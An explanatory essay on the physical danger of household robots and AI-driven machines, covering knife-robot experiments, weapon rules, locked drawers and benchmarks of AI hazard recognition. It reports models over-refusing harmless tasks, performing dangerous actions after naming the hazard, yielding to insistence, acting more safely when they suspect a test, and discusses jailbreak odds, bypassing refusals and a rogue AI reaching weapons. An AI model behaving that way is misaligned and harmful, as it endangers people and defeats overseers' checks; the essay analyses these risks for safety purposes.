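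In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software did not recognize that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about six metres.

Two crashes are too few to show whether such cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, and the researchers had to estimate how often humans crash, since many crashes go unreported. But the reported gap is large enough that moderate errors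 in that estimate would probably not reverse it.

A robot that can kill people can still make them safer than they would be without it. If a legislature banned software from driving cars, as it might ban software from firing guns, it might cause more road deaths than it prevented.

Robots without weapons can also be used to harm people deliberately. A person can already drive an ordinary car into a crowd, but someone who took over a fleet of self-driving cars might drive many of them into crowds at once. Waymo's crash figures don't measure this risk, because they cover how the cars behave while the company is in control.

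### Why humanoids are harder to stop safely

Most factory arms stay where they are when someone cuts their power, because they stand on a heavy base and brakes hold their joints. A wheeled robot with a low, wide body also stays upright. A humanoid on two legs has to keep correcting its balance and falls if its motors stop, so pressing its emergency stop can cause an injury.

A humanoid robot that is 1.6 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and has its centre of mass halfway up releases about 470 joules when it topples to the floor, nearly as much energy as the pistol bullet carries. If it falls without bending, its head is moving at almost 7 metres per second when it lands. A fall that starts from a five-degree lean takes a little over a second, which might give an alert adult time to step back but is too short for a baby on the floor to get out of the way.

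A person underneath the robot would also be trapped against the floor, which makes this a case of clamping. The robot's weight alone is about 590 newtons, over four times the 140-newton limit for a trapped chest. Even a 30-kilogram humanoid would exceed that limit if most of its weight came to rest on the chest. Its weight would probably be spread across several parts of the body and the floor, but this can't be relied on.

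According to IBF Solutions, an emergency stop under the new industrial standard is meant to stop all hazardous machine functions. It is unclear how a standing humanoid should do this. If its arm is pressing a child against a kitchen counter, cutting all power may release the arm but make the robot fall on the child. Leaving the power on keeps the robot upright but leaves the arm under the control of software that may have caused the problem.

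Designers have several partial solutions. The robot could crouch or sit before its power goes off, but this takes time and working balance software. It could cut power only to its arms and stay standing, but it may need its arms to recover if it loses its balance. Lower weight and soft coverings reduce the damage from any fall. A wheeled base can prevent most falls, but the robot then can't climb stairs. A factory can keep people further away from a humanoid than the robot is tall. For a 1.6-metre robot, this means a clear circle of about eight square metres, which would take up most of a kitchen.

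Existing standards were not written for machines of this kind. ISO has been drafting a new one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that stay upright only through continual correction. Because it is meant for industry, it would at best serve as a model for rules about robots in homes.

Little public evidence exists on how hard humanoid robots can hit people, and some of it comes from a lawsuit. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He claimed it had fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

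The allegation that the robot could break a skull is physically plausible, but the blow would have to be fast. In the spring model of contact, a robot fist with an effective mass of 5 kg would press on a skull with about 590 newtons if it struck at one metre per second. That is more than four times the skull's listed limit of 130 newtons, but breaking an adult's skull with a blunt blow usually takes several thousand. If the model still held at such forces, the fist would need to move at about 7 metres per second to reach 4,000 newtons. Measurements of the robot's top arm speed and impact force would therefore be better evidence of the danger than either side's description.

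## How robots can use ordinary objects as weapons

A robot can cause a fatal wound with a kitchen knife moving at a quarter of a metre per second, while its bare fist would have to move at several metres per second to break a skull. Nearly every home has knives, and a robot that does housework will have to handle them when it unloads the dishwasher. A hand that can grip a wooden spoon firmly enough to stir a stew can usually grip a knife too.

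A ban on mounting weapons on robots doesn't cover a robot that picks up a bread knife. The manufacturer sold the robot unarmed, a shop sold the owner the knife for cutting bread, and nobody attached the knife to the robot. The Massachusetts bill's clause on threats wouldn't help either, because nobody commits a crime if the robot turns around while carrying the knife to the sink and cuts a child who has just run in.

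### Tests with knives, scissors and a screwdriver

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger had earlier driven robot arms into crash-test dummies. In *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (2010), they studied injuries from sharp tools. They attached a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, one at a time, to a 14-kilogram robot arm with a reach of 1.1 metres. According to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)* (2010), they programmed the arm to cut, puncture and stab a lump of silicone and a leg of pork at different speeds. With the safety system off, some of the wounds would have been serious enough to kill a person.

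In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) describe one of the silicone tests, in which the arm moved the kitchen knife at only 0.25 metres per second, the speed that the industrial standard then recommended for robots working beside people. The blade still went in 35 millimetres, with a force of 220 newtons. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, the arm stopped because of a basic mechanism that protects it from damage. Without that mechanism, the blade might have gone deeper.

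This was a gentle movement by the standards for blunt contact. Under the speed formula for chest contact, a bare arm of this weight could move at about 0.7 metres per second, and 220 newtons is below the 280 newtons allowed for a brief knock. The knife was dangerous because it concentrated the force. A flat pad of ten square centimetres would spread the same 220 newtons over a thousand times the area of a one-square-millimetre knife point. Limits on speed and force are therefore a poor guide to the danger from a robot that may be holding something sharp.

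The researchers then turned on a collision detection system. The arm has a torque sensor in every joint, so it can measure forces along its whole length. When changes in those forces suggest a collision, the software stops the movement and lets the arm go slack. This reduced the kitchen knife's depth in the silicone from about an inch and a half to less than a quarter of an inch. It also made the cuts in the pork shallower and sometimes prevented them.

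A blade moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 6 millimetres in about 25 milliseconds, so the arm had to react very quickly. It could not react fast enough to soften a blunt blow, which is over almost as soon as the sensors register it. A stab takes longer because soft tissue gives way gradually. Haddadin and colleagues point out that collision detection therefore helps more with knives than with blunt blows, even though knives are far more dangerous at speeds up to 2 metres per second.

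Haddadin also tested the system on his own arm. He held it above a table while the robot attacked it with a knife, and his worst injury was a scratch, from a stab at about 0.75 metres per second. But the test had only one volunteer, who had planned the robot's movements himself and whose arm was free to move away from the blade. The injury might have been worse if the blade had pinned his arm against the table.

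The wounds in these experiments are only a rough guide to the injuries a home robot would cause. The researchers took the tools out of their handles and glued them into rigid mountings. A knife in a robot's fingers might slip or twist on impact, which would probably make a stab shallower. But a cheaper robot may not have torque sensors in every joint, so it might be slower to detect that it had hit someone.

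A more basic problem is that a robot has to push a knife through things to do its job. Live Science reported that the system could not distinguish between slicing a tomato and hitting an object that had rolled onto the cutting board. Suppose that cutting a carrot takes 30 newtons. An arm that stops at 10 newtons of resistance can't cut the carrot, while one that stops at 40 can cut it but can also press the blade into a finger with up to 40 newtons. The researchers suggested adding cameras or motion sensors to track nearby people. That may work for a child who walks up to the counter, but it is harder when someone is holding the carrot.

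The researchers had reservations about ever training home robots to use knives, even with their safety system. The system protects against accidents, but someone who wanted to stab a person with a robot could turn it off, as the researchers did for half of their own tests.

### How well robots choose and make tools

In the 2010 tests, people chose the tools and programmed every movement. Newer systems can choose tools themselves, even for uses the tool's maker never thought of.

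In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that a robot can use objects around it as tools. Their system, RoboTool, uses the language model GPT-4 to plan the robot's actions in four stages. It identifies what makes the task difficult, plans how to overcome it with the available objects, calculates positions and distances, and then writes the code that moves the robot.

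In one task, a four-legged robot had to get from one sofa to another. The first stage calculated that the gap was 0.4 metres wide and that the robot could cross only 0.1 metres. The second stage ruled out a strip of cloth as too thin and small, and planned to push a surfboard across the gap as a bridge. In other tasks, the robot had to use boxes as steps to climb onto a sofa, and push away a chair to free a lever that would lift a heavy cube.

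Xu and colleagues used a system called RoboTool to give a robot arm three tasks that involved things outside its reach. The arm used a hammer as a hook to pull in a milk carton. It used a stick to push a can onto a sheet of paper, then pulled the paper and can closer. It also assembled magnetic blocks into a stick to press a distant button. The researchers report that RoboTool solved tasks that would have been impossible without using tools in these ways, and did so much more often than the systems they compared it with.

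These tasks were easier than they look because RoboTool received a written description of the room, including each object's position, size and physical properties, and moved the robot using skills that people had already programmed. It had to infer that a hammer could serve as a hook, but it didn't have to find the hammer in a cluttered drawer or learn how to grip it. Xu and colleagues also mention RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, which inferred that a rock could serve as an improvised hammer, a much easier task than hitting a nail with the rock.

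In *VLMgineer* (2025), an AI model that can interpret images and text designs the tool. It writes code for the tool, along with the movements for using it. An evolutionary search then improves the tool and movements together by producing variations and building on the ones that work best. The test tasks are everyday ones that the robot can't do with its gripper alone.

Robots still aren't reliable in unfamiliar kitchens, as NEO's dependence on remote operators suggests. Household tasks are hard partly because small failures add up. RoboTool's plan for fetching the can had 15 steps. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would finish such a plan only about 46% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 86% of the time. The language models that do the planning have improved enormously since GPT-4, but better planning doesn't prevent physical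 mistakes such as dropping a wet glass.

A clumsy robot is less useful to someone who wants to attack a person with it, since the attack may fail halfway. But clumsiness also makes accidents more likely, such as dropping a knife on somebody's foot.

Skill with tools also doesn't imply bad intentions. RoboTool picked up the hammer because someone had asked for the milk, and it might keep doing harmless tasks for years if nobody gave it a harmful one. In a deliberate attack, the harmful aim has to come from somewhere else, such as an owner, a hacker or an AI system that its operators have lost control of. The robot's skill then determines how far it can carry out that aim.

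A robot's skill with objects can also cause accidents. If it looks for unusual uses of objects, it may find one that solves its task but endangers someone nearby. Suppose an owner asks a robot to open a stuck jar. A less inventive robot would give up, but this one tries to pry off the lid with a carving knife, which slips and cuts the owner's hand.

### What should count as a weapon

Since even a bread knife can kill, a weapon restriction could cover any tool that someone could use in an attack. It would then include knives and hammers, regardless of what their makers intended.

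A definition of "weapon" that covered ordinary objects would include cars, toy drones that can carry a small load, and 3D printers that can make parts for either. Taken literally, it would also ban most robots. In practice, a legislature would probably keep the definition and rely on the police not to enforce most of it, so owners would never know whether a robot that loads their dishwasher was legal.

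The wide definition also weakens the argument for the restriction. People find it reasonable to keep weapons from robots because they are thinking of guns and bombs, and the evidence that weapons make attacks deadlier is mostly about guns. Little of this applies to a robot that uses an ordinary object, such as a frying pan, as a weapon.

Someone who favours the wide definition could reply that it's only a way to set priorities. Any tool might be dangerous, so we should list them all and start with the most dangerous. This is sensible, but it means no longer treating all weapons alike, and most of the effort then goes into ranking the tools.

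A definition of weapons limited to devices designed to injure or kill is much easier to apply than a broader one. A police officer can recognize a rifle, and an owner knows that a potato peeler is allowed. But this definition still lets robots use every ordinary tool. That matters little for mass shootings, which require guns, but a great deal for accidents at home, where a robot will handle kitchen knives every day and may never come near a gun.

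The purpose of a design can also be hard to establish. A hunting knife and a boning knife may have almost the same blade, but companies market one for hunting and the other for the kitchen. Systems like *VLMgineer* make purpose even harder to establish, because there may be no human designer who had a use in mind for a particular tool. Suppose an AI model designs a long metal spike to pull weeds from between paving stones. The owner's request would be the best evidence of that purpose, but only if the system had kept a record of it.

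One compromise is to rank objects by how deadly they are. The American hospital figures give a preliminary ranking. Death rates after assaults were about 15% for guns, 1% for sharp objects and far less for blunt ones. If every attacker with a gun had used a knife instead, and had killed at the same rate as other knife attackers, the death rate for those attacks would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Replacing the knives with blunt objects would have lowered it by only about one more. On these figures, a rule covering only guns would achieve more than 90% of the reduction in the death rate that a rule covering both guns and blades could.

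This supports the narrow definition more than its critics might expect, at least for assaults. But the figures cover attacks by humans, and the ranking could be different for robots. Attacks with blunt objects are rarely fatal, partly because attackers get tired and victims fight back. A strong robot that kept swinging a hammer would not have those limits. The figures also exclude accidents and victims who died before reaching a hospital.

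A rule about which objects robots may use has to consider how useful each object is as well as how deadly. If deadliness were the only criterion, self-driving cars would be illegal, because cars would rank near the top of the list. A household robot has almost no use for a gun, so little would be lost by banning it. A knife is more useful to the robot, though its owner could chop the vegetables instead. A self-driving system can't do its job at all without a car. A reasonable rule might therefore ban guns and explosives outright, allow blades only under certain conditions, and leave wooden spoons unrestricted. Parents similarly let a child use blunt scissors years before a bread knife.

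The conditions for the middle group are where this gets difficult, because somebody has to control what the robot can physically get hold of.

### Keeping objects out of a robot's reach

The simplest way to keep dangerous objects from a robot is to lock them away. If a drawer has an ordinary mechanical lock and the owner keeps the key, the robot can't take a knife from it by mistake, and a hacker who takes over the robot from another country can't make it take one. The lock doesn't depend on the robot's software, so a software fault can't open it. An electronic lock on the same home network as the robot would be more convenient but much less safe. Neither kind of lock protects anyone from an owner who wants to misuse the robot, because the owner can unlock the drawer.

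Locking knives in a drawer requires the owner to put each one away by hand, and people forget. They also tend to leave knives out when the robot is working. Suppose the knives are on the counter or in the dishwasher for two hours after dinner, and the robot works in the kitchen for three hours a day, including those two. The knives are then locked away for about 92% of the day but only a third of the robot's working time. The drawer also has to be strong, because a robot that can lift a ten-kilogram shopping bag can probably pull open a flimsy drawer.

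A more flexible measure is a holder that releases a knife only for a set task. For example, a knife block could unlock when the owner has asked for chopped vegetables and a sensor finds nobody else in the room. The robot could then use a knife for cooking but have no access to one while vacuuming. This would prevent accidents in which a robot picks up a knife for a job that doesn't need one, such as opening a jar.

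The knife holder has no control over the knife once the robot has taken it. It could sound an alarm if the knife was not back in ten minutes, but a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second can cross a large house in ten or fifteen seconds. A short steel cable between the knife and the counter would keep the knife in the kitchen, but it would be awkward to cook with, hard to clean, and no protection for a person standing at the counter. The holder also can't detect a lie, so anyone who can ask the robot for chopped carrots can get it a knife.

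Instead of using a knife, a kitchen robot could put carrots into a machine with the blade behind a guard. Factories do this, with a separate machine for each kind of cutting. This is probably the safest arrangement for people nearby. But one knife can chop onions, slice bread and trim meat, so a home that replaced it would need several machines and somewhere to keep them.

Another possibility is to give the robot a list of things it may not grasp. 1X's rule that NEO may not pick up anything heavy, hot or sharp is roughly such a list. This approach works in every room, and the owner doesn't have to buy new furniture. However, the robot can't handle knives or hot saucepans, so the owner still has to do some of the chores it was supposed to take over.

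Such a list works only as well as the robot recognizes the objects on it. If a robot comes across ten knives a day and recognizes 99% of them, it will pick one up by mistake about once every ten days. At 99.9%, it will do so about once every hundred days. Most of these mistakes will hurt nobody, but even at the higher rate, a company with 10,000 such robots would have about 100 mistakes a day. The robot will also refuse some harmless objects. If it handles 200 of them a day and wrongly refuses 2%, that is four refusals a day, and an irritated owner may look for a way to turn the list off.

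Heat and weight are easier to check than sharpness. A robot can estimate an object's weight from the extra load on its motors as it lifts the object, and a temperature sensor in its palm can detect a hot pan. Neither check requires the robot to identify the object, so engineers could build both as safety-rated functions. To detect a blade, the robot usually has to rely on its AI model, which may miss a blade covered by something like a tea towel.

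A list of banned objects also works badly when a harmless object can be turned into a dangerous one. RoboTool joined magnetic blocks into a stick, for example, and a drinking glass becomes sharp when it breaks. Rules about properties, such as a ban on anything with a sharp edge, handle these cases better, but the robot still has to detect that the property has changed. The rules should also apply to remote operators, because if a 1X employee who takes over NEO to vacuum can override them, so can a hacker who steals that employee's password.

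The owner can also keep the robot out of certain rooms. Few people need a robot to tidy a workshop full of power tools, but banning it from the kitchen would rule out much of what people want a household robot for. A boundary that exists only on the robot's map fails if the robot miscalculates its location. A closed door is better, as long as the robot can't turn the handle. Neither helps if someone carries a steak knife to the dining table or leaves a chisel in the hall, where the robot is allowed to go. For a workshop in the cellar, the stairs may be the most dependable barrier, because a robot on wheels can't climb down them. It could still fall down them, so the owner should also keep the cellar door shut.

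## What a robot's software can prevent

Some people think that rules about guns and knives are misdirected because a robot's safety depends on its program, not on what it holds. A robot can safely slice bread beside a child if it is programmed well, but a bad program can make even an empty-handed robot crush the child with its arm. Rules about objects also work poorly when the right action depends on context. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chainsaw, which a construction robot may need to pick up to demolish a wooden structure, but which a robot butler should not pick up when clearing the dining table.

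Because software can fail, what a robot is holding affects how badly it might hurt somebody. Suppose 10,000 household robots each do 20 tasks a day and make a dangerous movement once in 100,000 tasks, or 730 times a year in total. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of these movements kills somebody when the robot's hand is empty, and one in 20 when it holds a knife. The robots would then kill about one person a year if their hands were always empty and about 36 if they always held knives. To make them as safe with knives as without, their maker would need software that failed one-fiftieth as often.

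### A request to stab someone

Suppose a household robot is cutting bread when a teenager tells it to jab his brother with the knife to get him off the sofa. The robot's AI model, its planner, its safety-rated functions or a person in the room could still prevent the injury.

Only the AI model, which receives the words and the camera image, can recognize that "jab him" means stabbing a person. It can do this even when the object is a fork or a screwdriver that no written rule covers. But the model does not measure force, so it might accept a request for a "gentle poke" without being able to tell how hard the arm will press.

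If the model accepts the request, the planner looks for a path from the bread board to the sofa. The maker can program it to check every path against fixed rules, such as keeping a blade at least 50 centimetres from any person. The check is a geometric calculation, so nothing the teenager says can change the result. However, the planner relies on other software to identify the blade in the gripper and the person on the sofa. If the brother is under a blanket and the vision software classifies him as a cushion, the path passes the check.

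The safety-rated functions still cap the arm's speed and force, but they can't detect whether it is holding a knife or a wooden spoon. A cap of 0.25 metres per second would give the brother more time to move. Haddadin and colleagues' tests suggest that a knife can still cause a deep wound at that speed.

The remaining safeguard is the boys' mother, who can press the emergency stop. She is better placed to judge the situation than any of the robot's systems, but at 0.25 metres per second the blade crosses the last 50 centimetres in two seconds. She has time to stop it if she is watching with the button beside her, but not if she is upstairs. The button should cut power to the motors without relying on the robot's main computer. Shouting "stop" is less dependable because the word has to go through a microphone and the AI model, and the model may be what went wrong. Designers also have to decide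 what the hand does when the power goes off, since a gripper that opens will drop the knife and one that stays closed will leave it pointing at somebody.

Only the safety-rated functions among these protections normally have a stated failure rate. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by performance level. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. If 10,000 robots each worked three hours a day, the fleet would average at most about one such failure every 33 days. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a speed cap, for example, matters only when the planner commands a speed above it.

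Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI model in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the AI laboratory Google DeepMind describes a layered approach to safety, with reasoning about dangerous situations at the top and systems such as collision avoidance at the bottom. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a later model can stop a humanoid when a person is nearby and resume work once the area is clear. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. This suggests that the model's stop is a useful addition to a safety-rated stop, not a replacement for one.

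### How well AI models recognize danger

Google DeepMind has published several sets of tests, called ASIMOV, that measure how well AI models judge physical danger. Sermanet and colleagues made the first set in March 2025 from hospital injury reports and ordinary images of homes and offices. An AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested changes that would make the images risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made those changes. Gemini then wrote instructions for a robot in those scenes, and people labelled many of the instructions as desirable or undesirable.

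For each risky scene, Gemini also wrote safety rules against the undesirable actions, and the researchers combined these into "constitutions" that an AI model reads before it judges a request. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro found that this broke a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, so the model and the human raters still disagreed on about one judgement in six, though some of these would be cases where the model rejected a harmless request.

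An owner or inspector can read written rules, and a hospital can have different ones from a building site. But anyone who gets into the robot's software may be able to rewrite them. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed sets of rules, or constitutions, held up better than short ones when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised. A short rule such as "do what is best for people" depends on the model being trustworthy.

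*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a harder set of tests, ASIMOV-2.0. In one test, models read about a scene, such as a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth, and chose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would change the danger, with a best score of 74%. The models were also worse at recognizing risks in videos than in text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower.

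In another test, the researchers told models about a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A household robot would need a similar skill to follow a do-not-grasp list, so these results suggest that its AI model alone may not reliably keep it away from knives.

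Judging when to act is also difficult. Jindal and colleagues showed models short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, a knife moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 19 centimetres, and a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than a metre.

Newer models have probably improved on these scores. Hansen and Xu report that in July 2026 Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. But Jindal and colleagues found that small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, and a robot often needs a small model because it has to react quickly or keep working without an internet connection.

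### Models that recognize a danger and act anyway

A model can identify an action as dangerous and still carry it out. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested robot planners in a simulated home and found that a better language model improved the plans but barely improved safety awareness. The most cautious of eight planners rejected only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also describes a later set of 1,350 hazardous tasks, on which many planners identified the hazard but failed to plan around it.

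Language models can accept robot tasks that most people would refuse at once. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models assess tasks for robots that work with people. The models accepted some dangerous and unlawful tasks, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. A journal published the preprint in 2025, but the models it covers are now old.

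*SayDo* (Alt, November 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It gave six current AI models eleven tasks in which the instruction was innocent but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one, a family member asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt presented each task in six ways, ranging from a chat question about what an imagined robot should do to a simulation in which the model controlled a robot arm, receiving camera images and issuing one command at a time. The clue to the danger was always available. If the model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without saying anything new about the danger.

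The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of trials in chat, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled the arm. They put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 trials when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step.

The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% in all six versions, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranged between 11% and 31% with no clear trend. A robot maker who read only the chat results would have thought that DeepSeek's model was about as safe as OpenAI's.

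In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. DeepSeek's model wrote that mixing bleach and hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured the bleach into the acid and planned to mention the gas in its final report. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step trials, but complied in another 54 after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in to the operator's insistence. Alt suspects that developers' safety training covers conversations far better than robot control. That would fit the difference between models, but his tests can't confirm it.

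The GPT models' caution made them less useful. When the danger was removed from the tasks, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of them unfinished when it controlled the arm and GPT-6.1 Sol left 20%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. Some of these failures came from the simulator, but in others the robot stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. When the scene offered a safe way to do a dangerous job, both models declined 84% of the time. An owner who gets that many refusals may switch to a more obedient model.

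Alt's study used only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, so the scores of individual models could change a lot with other tasks. A language model judged the answers in the chat versions, though its judgments matched Alt's on 48 of the 50 answers he checked.

Tests on physical robots gave similarly uneven results. Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on robots, found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit hob and a utensil in a toaster, according to *Google's new robot learns not to harm children*, a 2026 report by Iran's Mehr News. Stabbing a doll looks violent in almost any description, but putting down a can is an ordinary movement, and the model has to take the hob into account to detect the danger.

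A robot can also move dangerously without accepting a harmful request. *LEASH* (2026) reports that researchers testing a safety add-on of the same name on a real robot arm excluded one model, GPT-6 Luna, to protect the operators, because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. A speed cap would make such movements less dangerous, but a better refusal policy would not prevent them.

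### Models that produce movements directly

The models in Alt's tests issue commands such as "pick" and "place", which other software can check before the arm moves. A robot that uses a vision-language-action model may have no separate planner to check its actions.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen such models and close relatives with instructions that, if followed, would hurt somebody directly or create a hazard such as a fire. Under its strictest criterion, a model passed only if it kept the robot practically still, so a small twitch counted as a failure even if the robot would never have reached anyone. Ten of the thirteen failed every time, and the best, OpenVLA, failed 95.67% of the time. The results suggest that these models almost always respond to an instruction by moving.

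Training can teach a robot to refuse dangerous instructions. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model called π0 on safe tasks, then gave a real robot running it dangerous instructions that required similar movements. In tasks that involved handing something to a baby, the robot completed the unsafe version in 82 of 100 trials. After training that included refusals, it completed none. Across all tasks, the rate of dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the success rate on safe tasks stayed at about 46% to 47%.

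This is a large improvement with almost no loss of usefulness, at least for the kinds of danger the researchers had in mind. Homes will also present dangers that no developer thought of. The researchers also warn that a robot may complete few dangerous tasks because it is clumsy. If it starts to mix two dangerous liquids and drops the bottle, it has not refused the task, and a later version with a better grip might complete it.

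### When someone tries to defeat the software

Researchers have got robots that run on language models to accept harmful commands. Security flaws have also let outsiders take control of commercial robots.

Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak in November 2026 to measure how well models resist disguised requests for unsafe actions. Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions in the company's newest system, resisted 99.5% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying an Ars Technica report, gives 98.8% and 73.5% on 1,500 prompts. The articles may be reporting different measurements. Both pairs of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified its figures.

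Either way, Argon is a large improvement on a model only a few months older. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 will work is about 39%. With the 98.8% figure, it is about 70%. Attempts on one model are probably not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again. A maker could also lock the robot after several refusals. That would help against a stranger, but an owner could take the robot offline and install a model that refuses nothing.

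An outsider who takes over the robot's main computer can bypass the AI model and its refusals by sending commands straight to the planner or the motors. Whether the other protections survive depends on how the maker built them. A force cap would still work if it runs on a separate processor and a technician can change it only with a cable and a key. If the main computer also runs the cap, the intruder can remove it. An emergency stop wired directly to the motor power still works if somebody is there to press it. The manufacturer could also disable the robot remotely, unless the intruder has cut the connection.

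### What a missing weapon adds

A program can prevent many more kinds of harm than a weapon restriction can. One instruction not to injure people covers knives, hot soup and stairs, which are all still dangerous when a robot has no gun. A software update can extend the program to cover a danger nobody had considered when the robot left the factory.

However, software is also easy to change remotely, and every copy has the same faults. Suppose an update makes a robot's vision software mistake a certain black-handled carving knife for a spatula. If the maker installs the update in 10,000 homes overnight, every robot whose owner has that knife will have the fault. As with the drones discussed earlier, another update can correct it once somebody notices.

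An intruder who finds one security flaw might control all 10,000 robots in a fleet within an hour, but guns can't be sent over the internet. To arm the robots, the intruder would need 10,000 guns and someone to deliver each one. A weapon restriction therefore seems most valuable against large-scale takeovers, in which all the software may fail at once. It is less valuable in a home with an unlocked knife drawer, since the intruder can use whatever the robot can reach.

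Hardware and software restrictions can also make up for each other's gaps. Suppose a child runs into a robot's arm while the robot is tidying the kitchen, and a safety-rated function limits the arm's speed and force. If the robot's hand is empty, the child probably gets a bruise at worst, but if it holds a knife, the child could get a deep wound despite those limits. If the knives are locked in a drawer but the arm has no force limit, it could still crush the child against the counter.

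If the two protections fail independently, using both is much safer than using either alone. For example, if the AI model wrongly accepts one dangerous request in 100 and the knife drawer is unlocked one time in 20, both protections fail once in 2,000 dangerous requests.

That calculation is wrong if one fault can defeat both the lock and the model's refusals. Suppose the owner replaces the mechanical lock with an electronic one that the robot's account can open. An intruder who takes over the account can then unlock the drawer and bypass the refusals. A malicious owner can also defeat both, because he controls the drawer and the software.

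When the AI model itself enforces the rules about knives, adding a second rule does not protect people from a knife the model fails to recognize. Suppose a robot has one rule against picking up blades without permission and another against moving a blade near people, and its model fails to recognize one knife in 100. A robot that mistakes a carving knife for a spatula will break both rules, so both fail for one knife in 100. If the two rules failed independently, both would fail for only one knife in 10,000.

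An AI model that escaped human control could defeat all the protections that depend on its judgement, because it could give good answers in every safety test and then ignore the rules at home. Alt found a mild version of this problem. DeepSeek's model took the dangerous action in 24% of the trials in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it would be in a real kitchen, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. If a model did turn against its operators, they would have to rely on a force cap it could not rewrite, a stop button wired to the motor power, and a locked drawer it could neither break open nor persuade anyone to unlock.

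## How an AI system could reach weapons it was not given

If a knife is locked in a drawer to keep it from a household robot, an AI system that had turned against its operators could ask somebody to open the drawer. The system also wouldn't need a robot, because software in a data centre can send messages, write programs and move money. A rule about what robots may carry therefore doesn't limit it directly.

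People disagree more sharply about weapon restrictions when the danger is loss of control than when it is accidents or misuse. Many of the arguments appear in one exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In a 2023 post there, *Limit intelligent weapons*, Lucas Pfeifer argued that the first step towards AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill. He accepted that such weapons can be precise and can spare soldiers, but thought these benefits didn't justify the risk that the machines would turn on the people they were meant to protect.

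Pfeifer's main reason was that weapons can destroy whole cities in a day, whereas social and economic changes take months or years and leave people time to respond. He also reasoned that an escaped language model could do only as much damage as the systems it broke into allowed, so the most dangerous model would be one that got into military hardware. Most replies were critical. Some commenters thought a capable AI system would get weapons anyway, and others thought it wouldn't need them.

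### Breaking into the networks that command weapons

If an army fires a drone's weapon by remote control, a computer has to send the command. An AI system that took over that computer would control an armed drone without building or buying one.

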